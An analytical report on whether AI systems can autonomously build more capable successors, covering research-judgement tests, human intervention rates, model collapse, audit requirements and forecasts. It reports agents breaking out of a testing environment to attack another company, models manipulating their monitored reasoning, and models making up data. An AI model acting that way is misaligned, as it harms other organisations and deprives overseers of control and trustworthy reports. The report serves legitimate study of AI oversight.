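Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researcher had done badly, so even an average alternative would often be better. The comparison therefore doesn't show that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's staff. If two equally good researchers each make the right choice 70% of the time, independently of each other, the second will have made a better choice in 70% of the cases where the first was wrong. The same is true if the two are swapped.

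Anthropic also tested the models on 127 moments where the researcher had made a strong choice, and they won only about 20% of the time. If every research decision resembled those in one of the two sets, Mythos Preview would do better than the researchers overall only if they took wrong turns more than two-thirds of the time. Skilled researchers probably don't go wrong that often. The second set is also some evidence that the judge, a Claude model, didn't simply prefer Claude's ideas, since it would then have favoured them in both sets.

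The increase from 51% to 64% is better evidence than the 64% alone, because both models were tested on the same moments. It suggests that Claude became better at spotting when a line of work was unproductive. A company could use this ability immediately by having Claude question a researcher's plan, even if the researcher still made the final choice. Choosing a good next step is easier than choosing a good project, where a mistake can take months to discover.

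Agents also still need help once they have a goal. At OpenAI, people stepped in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, so a success rate that includes the assisted tasks overstates what agents can do alone. If agents succeeded at 80% of such tasks, for example, they would have completed fewer than 40% without help. They might have completed some of the assisted tasks alone, because people sometimes step in unnecessarily.

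Planning makes up very little of the text that OpenAI's agents produce, but they may still be able to plan. A decision that occupies a team for a month may take only a paragraph to write down, and researchers may prefer to make such decisions themselves.

### Who did each part

The table sorts the demonstrations by who did each part of the work. None is reported to have improved a successor to the model that did the research. AlphaEvolve came closer, since Google used its faster code to train Gemini. The Darwin Gödel Machine used its own improvements but changed only its scaffold. People still supervise the 26% of model development that Claude leads at Anthropic.

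| Research | Who set the goal | Who ran the work | Who or what judged the result | Use in a successor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding up training code | Anthropic's staff | Claude | Timing and correctness checks chosen by people | None; this was a test |
| Late-stage NanoGPT speedrun | People who run the contest | Six models in separate runs | METR's repeat runs and the contest's maintainer | None reported |
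| Learning from a weaker model | Anthropic's researchers, who also suggested starting points | Nine Claude agents | An automatic score, with people watching for cheating | None; people tried one method on the older Claude Sonnet 4 without a clear gain |
| Post-training for one exam at a time | The benchmark's designers | Agents, some with scaffolds built for the task | Fixed tests | None reported |
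| Post-training one general model | Researchers at ByteDance and universities | Four Claude agents | Fixed tests, including a hidden set | None; the agents trained a smaller, separate model |
| Writing four research papers | People, who chose among ideas proposed by AI | Agents, with people stopping failed experiments | People and AI reviewers | None reported |
| Choosing the next research step | Anthropic's researchers | Claude proposed a step, but no one carried it out | A Claude model that knew how the session ended | None; this was a test |

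## Why fully autonomous self-building has not been demonstrated

By late 2026, no AI agent was known to have built a more capable successor that then took over the work. AI systems may be unable to do the whole job, or perhaps nobody has let them try with the compute that a frontier model needs. Both could be true. It is also possible that a company has done it in secret.

### Ability, permission and secrecy

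Anthropic's June essay says "We are not there yet" and attributes the gap to Claude still being much worse than skilled people at choosing goals. OpenAI's target of an automated researcher by 2028 also implies that its current systems fall short. These admissions are fairly credible because both companies benefit from appearing to be ahead, but their own safety thresholds also give them a reason to understate what their models can do.

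How often people intervene is better evidence of whether AI systems lack the ability to do the whole job or only the permission. At OpenAI, people still intervened in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If the systems lacked only permission, researchers would rarely need to correct them on long tasks. Building a frontier model is a much larger job, which takes a large staff many months.

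Lack of permission is harder to rule out as an explanation, because no company has reported giving an AI system the compute for a frontier model and letting it work alone. The closest published attempt that Chen and colleagues found is much smaller. A-Evolve-Training ran the post-training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks with no person involved. In each of four rounds, it proposed changes to the data and the training recipe, launched the runs, read the results and decided what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard where the best human entry scored 0.87, and came eighth out of about 4,000. So for post-training, at least, agents may be able to do more alone than companies usually let them. But people had set the objective and the range of changes the system could make, and the base model already existed.

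When OpenAI interrupted some of its training in July 2026, it gave a clear sign that people still control the pace. Kahn reports that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had broken out of a testing environment and attacked Hugging Face, another AI company. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service used for training. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI says this didn't halt all research, and that some work resumed under stronger controls while other work stayed paused.

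Training compute fell sharply because people decided to restrict it, which is good evidence that people control the pace of training. It's weaker evidence that AI can't build its own successor, since a system that could would also have to stop if people cut off its compute. Controlling training also doesn't mean controlling everything agents do, and these agents had already entered systems they weren't supposed to enter.

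Developers' unwillingness to allow fully autonomous self-building may become a larger part of why it has not been demonstrated. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in September that he expected confidence in monitoring to limit AI progress more and more. Companies look for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes as it works, but newer models can manipulate that reasoning and sometimes complete complex tasks without writing any. Pachocki hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards. If they do, developers might not let a system build its successor until some time after it becomes able to.

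The least likely explanation is that a developer has succeeded in secret, though outsiders can't rule that out. METR reviewed data on Anthropic's released and unreleased models, looked at its compute and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Lorica. METR also read the private version of Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. It would have been unlikely to agree if one of those models had been building its own successors. But METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and it investigated only one company.

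Public statements can also differ from what a company believes privately. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, though the gain was still less than twofold. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and considered a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The versions differ in emphasis about a number close to two, whereas hiding an AI that builds its own successors would take a far larger deception. Still, Anthropic's essay points out that training runs are much easier to conceal than missile silos, so a lack of public evidence means less for developers that publish little.

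The best-supported explanation for why no AI has been shown to build a frontier model on its own is therefore that current systems can't do the whole job. It's less clear which abilities they lack and how long they will lack them.

### The argument from research judgement

The most common argument that AI systems can't yet build their successors has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Building a better successor takes good research judgement.
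2. It is hard to check whether research judgement is good.
3. Training works best on tasks with results that people or software can check.
4. So research judgement lags behind a model's other abilities.

In Anthropic's essay, Favaro and Clark respond to the first premise by arguing that most progress comes from incremental work that Claude already does well. This reply is stronger than it may seem, because fully autonomous self-building requires only a more capable successor, not an idea as important as the Transformer. A system could build such a successor by finding and combining a few hundred small improvements.

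But incremental work takes judgement too. If a model's error suddenly jumps during a training run, the cause could be corrupted text, a failing chip, an overly aggressive setting, or a fluctuation that will pass. Someone has to decide whether to stop a very expensive run. Someone also has to decide which small improvements go into the final recipe, since two changes that help separately may do harm together. OpenAI describes progress as depending on many steps going right at once, so that a failure in any of them can hold up the entire process.

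So the first premise holds in a weaker form. A system needs enough judgement to make ordinary decisions reliably, but not the judgement of a great scientist. This makes the gap look smaller, but a gap remains.

### Why judgement is hard to check

Some research judgement can be tested by having a model predict which of two ideas will work better and then trying both. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan et al.) cites an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which ideas would score higher on benchmarks and in some cases beat human experts.

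Models do worse at judging whole proposals. SoundnessBench pairs 1,099 research proposals, reconstructed from papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, with reviewers' ratings of the papers' soundness. Twelve frontier models were consistently too optimistic about the proposals. Chen and colleagues report that, based on the benchmark, none was reliable enough to act alone as the first check on rigour. This is a serious weakness in a system that has to decide how to use its own compute, because an overly optimistic judge will approve many bad experiments.

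Cost is also a problem because some ideas must be tested at full scale. A company that can afford ten such tests a year gets ten results a year to train a model's judgement on, and each result has several possible explanations. By comparison, software can check thousands of programs or short proofs in a day.

It's harder still to check whether a question was worth asking. Suppose a system's goal is to raise a model's score for fixing software bugs. It could run its experiments honestly, notice its own mistakes and raise the score every month, long after the score had stopped predicting whether programmers found the model useful. Chen and colleagues call this "frame lock-in", and they argue that better checking can't fix it, because every check takes the question as given. A company's staff can notice the problem because they also talk to customers and use the model themselves.

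The second premise is therefore mostly right, but it covers two difficulties. One is judging a proposed research direction, which can be checked in principle, though checking is often slow and expensive. The other is noticing that the whole direction has stopped mattering, for which there is no agreed test.

### Training without an outside check

The evidence for the third premise is fairly strong. In an experiment called the Mirror Loop, models from three companies criticised and revised their own answers for ten rounds without outside information. The size of the revisions fell by 55% over the ten rounds, and Chen and colleagues describe the result as reformulation rather than progress. A single check against something external, in the third round, was enough to make the revisions larger again.

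Agents also struggle to write good instructions for themselves. On the SkillsBench benchmark, procedures written by people raised agents' success rates by 16.2 percentage points, while those written by language models gave no measurable gain.

Training a model on its own unchecked judgements can make it worse. If a model rewards its own answers according to how confident it is, its most confident mistakes get the largest rewards, and it learns to repeat them. Chen and colleagues call this a self-confirming loop. It can arise without any intention to cheat if the judge shares the blind spots of the system it judges.

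Models can also get worse when they train repeatedly on text that earlier models wrote, a process called model collapse. Suppose one sentence in a thousand concerns a rare subject, and each new model trains only on 1,000 sentences written by the model before it. There is a 37% chance (0.999 to the power 1,000) that none of those sentences mentions the subject. If that happens, the next model can't write about it, and neither can any later model. Over many generations, unusual material disappears and the models' output becomes more uniform. Shumailov and colleagues showed this kind of decline in a *Nature* paper that Chen and colleagues treat as the main evidence for the pessimistic view.

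Other researchers treat collapse as an engineering problem. They have kept models improving by mixing in real data, filtering what the models generate and tying rewards to outside results. Chen and colleagues conclude that a completely closed loop degrades, but that practical systems don't have to be completely closed. Nobody knows the minimum amount of outside information a model needs to keep improving.

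An AI that builds its own successor would still get some outside information from its experiments, such as whether a piece of code ran, how much memory it used and how many test questions the new model got right. Model collapse is therefore a poor argument that self-building is impossible. The risk of collapse is greatest for judgement, because a system that trained its successor on its own opinions about which projects are worthwhile would get little outside information to correct them.

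A reliable check isn't always enough either. Chen and colleagues cite work by Lin in which models learned to write code from tests with clear right and wrong answers. The models' success rate rose and then collapsed within a single training run, sometimes almost to zero. A person or system still has to notice that training has gone wrong and work out why.

### Whether judgement will stay behind

Even if all three premises are right, they support only the conclusion that judgement improves more slowly than other abilities. It could lag by a year or by decades. Favaro and Clark think judgement may be just another skill that AI lacks for a time and then acquires, like explaining why a joke is funny, solving linguistic riddles or working out what other people believe. Models got good at these even though none of them has an automatic checker.

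The comparison is encouraging but imperfect. Models learned from the enormous amount people have written about jokes and each other's beliefs, but people have written much less about why they dropped a promising research project early on. Published papers mostly describe what worked and include few of the decisions that researchers got wrong. AI companies can fill part of this gap with records of their own researchers at work. Anthropic already uses such records to test whether Claude can choose a better next step than a researcher who made a poor choice, and newer models have done better than older ones.

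Critics of the argument find their best example in mathematics, where AI solved famous open problems in 2026. People used to think that finding such proofs took a kind of taste that models lacked. In December, Anthropic posted a five-page paper by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about operators on infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers.

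A computer can't check an AI research agenda the way it can check these proofs. It can verify every line of a formal proof, so a system can try an enormous number of approaches and detect with certainty when one succeeds. But if a company spends a year on new network designs and its models improve, it can't be sure whether a year spent on better data would have helped more. For these proofs, mathematicians had also chosen the problem decades earlier and agreed that it was important.

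This answers only part of the objection. A system searching for a hard proof has to decide which approaches deserve more effort long before it can check a finished argument. The results in mathematics suggest that models can learn this kind of judgement within a problem by training on final answers that software can check. The same may happen in areas of AI research where experiments need little compute and give clear results, such as making training code run faster. Models are least likely to learn how to choose which problems to work on in this way.

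### Mistakes that add up

Building a frontier model involves a long chain of decisions, and some early mistakes can spoil everything that follows. Suppose a project has 200 steps, each step depends on the ones before, and a system gets each step right 99% of the time. If it never corrects a mistake, the chance that the whole project succeeds is 0.99 to the power 200, or about 13%.

The chance of success rises quickly if the system can find and repair its own mistakes. The table shows the effect on one project and on five consecutive projects, where each successor builds the next.

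| Share of mistakes that the system corrects | One project of 200 steps succeeds | Five generations in a row succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | less than 0.01% |
| 50% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 90% | 82% | 37% |
| 99% | 98% | 90% |

The calculation is too pessimistic in some ways. Most mistakes don't ruin a project, and a system with spare compute can discard a bad successor and try again. Later generations could also be better at catching mistakes, since each successor is supposed to be more capable.

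It is also too generous because it treats every mistake as equally easy to catch. A crash is obvious, but a test that has leaked into the training data produces a high score that looks like success. A system is especially likely to miss mistakes that come from its own blind spots, which it may pass on to a successor that it trains and grades. Favaro and Clark worry about misalignment for this reason. They write that the rare misbehaviour of today's models could become more frequent and less understood as models build their successors.

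Models can also hide failures. In Chen and colleagues' test, SciIntegrity-Bench, the only correct response is to admit that a task can't be completed honestly. Seven leading models failed 34.2% of the time. When necessary data were missing, all seven made up data and differed only in whether they disclosed it. A later system that relied on such a result would start from a false premise.

There is some evidence that systems can catch subtle mistakes too. Partway through its run, A-Evolve-Training was setting record scores on its own internal measure while its results on the outside test weren't improving. The system detected this and began to treat a candidate's high internal score as a warning. Human researchers make the same diagnosis when a benchmark stops being useful. But the system could detect the problem only because people had supplied an outside test for comparison.

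Agents are also getting better at long tasks. According to Anthropic's essay, Claude Opus 3 succeeded half the time in March 2024 on software tasks that take people about four minutes. A year later, Claude Sonnet 3.7 did so on tasks of about an hour and a half, and a year after that, Claude Opus 4.6 did so on 12-hour tasks. If the risk of a fatal mistake were the same in every hour, Opus 4.6 would finish a 40-hour task only about 10% of the time. But the essay reports that the task length doubles roughly every four months, and under the same assumption each doubling halves the hourly risk. So although the accumulation of errors explains well why current agents need people on long projects, it is a weak reason to think they always will.

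### What a convincing demonstration would require

A company that wanted to show fully autonomous self-building would have to rule out more ordinary explanations for its success. The metrics Chan and colleagues propose for tracking automation in general would supply much of the evidence.

The compute for a demonstration would have to be fixed in advance, at roughly what human researchers would need for a similar improvement, so that nobody could keep adding chips until the system succeeded. The budget should cover training, experiments, running the agents and every failed attempt. Chan and colleagues recommend that companies record how they divide their compute among research activities, which would let an auditor check the total.

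The company would also need a complete log showing that nobody steered the work. It could start with what Chan and colleagues call a permission list, the actions that AI systems may take without human approval. That list covers only what the system was allowed to do, so the log would also have to include every message from a person, every restart and every change to the code or tests. Chan and colleagues suggest software that tracks how researchers spend their time, which could reveal informal help that nobody recorded. Rejecting a weak idea would count as steering. If someone stopped the run for safety, the log should record that and the reason.

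Choosing which runs to publish can also be a form of steering. Suppose a company starts twenty autonomous projects and announces the one that produced a better model. No person intervened in that project, but people picked the good successor out from nineteen bad ones. The company should register each attempt before it starts and report them all. This problem wouldn't arise if the system itself ran all twenty projects within its budget and picked the best result.

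The successor would have to be better at AI research. The company could give the old and new systems the same research problems, with equal compute and scaffolds, and compare the results. People outside the project should write the problems and keep them secret so that the old system can't train its successor to pass. Chan and colleagues also recommend comparing AI working alone with people working alone and with mixed teams. The system could qualify as autonomous even if people still greatly improved the results, but a company would then lose a lot by leaving people out. Their warning about existing benchmarks also applies here, because real research takes longer and has vaguer goals than most tests.

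A demonstration of fully autonomous self-building would need at least two generations, both built under the same conditions. With only one, the first system might have passed on skill at research tests but not the ability to build a better system. A third generation would be more convincing, because some flaws take time to show.

Finally, people outside the company would have to verify all this. METR's investigation at Anthropic shows that outsiders can get access, but also where that access falls short. Anthropic said its redactions protected confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say which ones depended on redacted evidence. To verify a demonstration of self-building, auditors would also need to read the complete log and rerun the tests, even if the public never saw the methods. Chan and colleagues similarly suggest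 sharing sensitive figures only with auditors or key government officials.

Attempting autonomous self-building with small models would be safer, but a small model may not be able to build its successor. If a frontier model trains a series of small models instead, as agents have already done, none of the small models has built its own successor. The most informative experiment might therefore be possible only with models powerful enough to make it dangerous. A-Evolve-Training and similar projects can test whether agents can complete long runs without help, but they don't avoid this problem.

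### What people forecast

Forecasts about recursive self-improvement concern different events, though they often sound alike. Jack Clark's forecast is about fully autonomous self-building. He gives a 60% chance that, by the end of 2028, a system could design its successor by itself. The June essay he wrote with Favaro gives the kind of evidence behind such a forecast, including the growth in task length and results on CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Models succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly solved the benchmark fifteen months later. Reproducing research takes much less judgement than deciding what to research, so these results are better evidence that AI will take over the rest of the work than that it will build its successor by itself.

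OpenAI's March 2028 date for its planned AI researcher is a goal, and a company can set a goal it does not expect to reach. Kahn describes the planned researcher as setting its own research questions with less human input. People would still supervise it, so success would bring developers larger compounding gains but not necessarily fully autonomous self-building.

In November 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier that year, he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. Rapid progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind, so his forecast depends heavily on how far success with checkable proofs carries over to research that no computer can check. An AI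 that matched the best AI researchers at everything, including judgement, would probably be able to build its successor, whether or not a company allowed it to.

Ege Erdil, another AI researcher, expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Patel published on 27 November, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median estimate of 2040 for full automation. Chan and colleagues cite earlier work by Erdil and Barnett on compute bottlenecks, which could dampen an acceleration even if AI did most of the research.

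Ajeya Cotra is much more worried about the near future. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), she starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before. If compute and algorithmic efficiency used to contribute equally to capability growth, and compute keeps growing at its old rate, efficiency has to improve three times as fast for total growth to double. If chips for experiments and researchers' labour matter equally in finding those improvements, tripling the pace with the same chips takes nine times as much labour. After allowing for other values and for ideas getting harder to find, Cotra estimates very roughly a tenfold gain in researchers' effective labour. If gains like this keep compounding, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

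Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times from internal models, which seems to support this. But a reasonable reading of the staff survey in March was a gain of only 1.5 to 2.5 times. Either AI became much more helpful after that, or the doubling owes less to AI than METR thinks, or Cotra's simple model exaggerates how much labour a doubling requires. She didn't see the redacted evidence, and she calls the extrapolation naive herself. Mowshowitz extrapolates in the same way to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year, but accepts that the estimates may be wrong, bottlenecks may appear or companies may choose to stop. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, which makes a continued speed-up more plausible but doesn't establish that people will become unnecessary.

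METR's 2025 pilot study, *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, is now mostly of historical interest. It said that if trends continued, agents might in under a decade match human researchers on difficult projects that take months. Patel now expects them to match the best AI researchers in about two years. The study's participants gave probabilities for how fast progress would be, regardless of whether humans or AI did the research.

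| Forecast | Outcome | What it concerns | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | A system that can design its own successor | Fully autonomous self-building | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| OpenAI | An automated researcher under human supervision | Compounding returns to developers | A goal for March 2028 |
| Patel | AI that matches the best human AI researchers | The ability that self-building would require | Within a couple of years |
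| Erdil | An intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any expert | Acceleration and its result | About 20% before 2029 |
| Cotra | Superintelligence | The present acceleration, if it compounds | Within a year, by naive extrapolation |
| METR's 2025 study | Combined growth in compute and efficiency three times as fast | Acceleration from any cause | Median of 20% among AI experts and 8% among forecasters, by 2029 |

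Some of these forecasts are compatible even though their numbers look far apart. Someone could agree with Clark that AI will probably be able to build its successor by the end of 2028, and with Erdil that an intelligence explosion before 2029 is unlikely, because each successor might take longer to build than the last or need more chips than anyone has. Clark and Patel could also be right about what AI can do even if no one sees an AI build its successor, because companies might keep people in charge of every training run.
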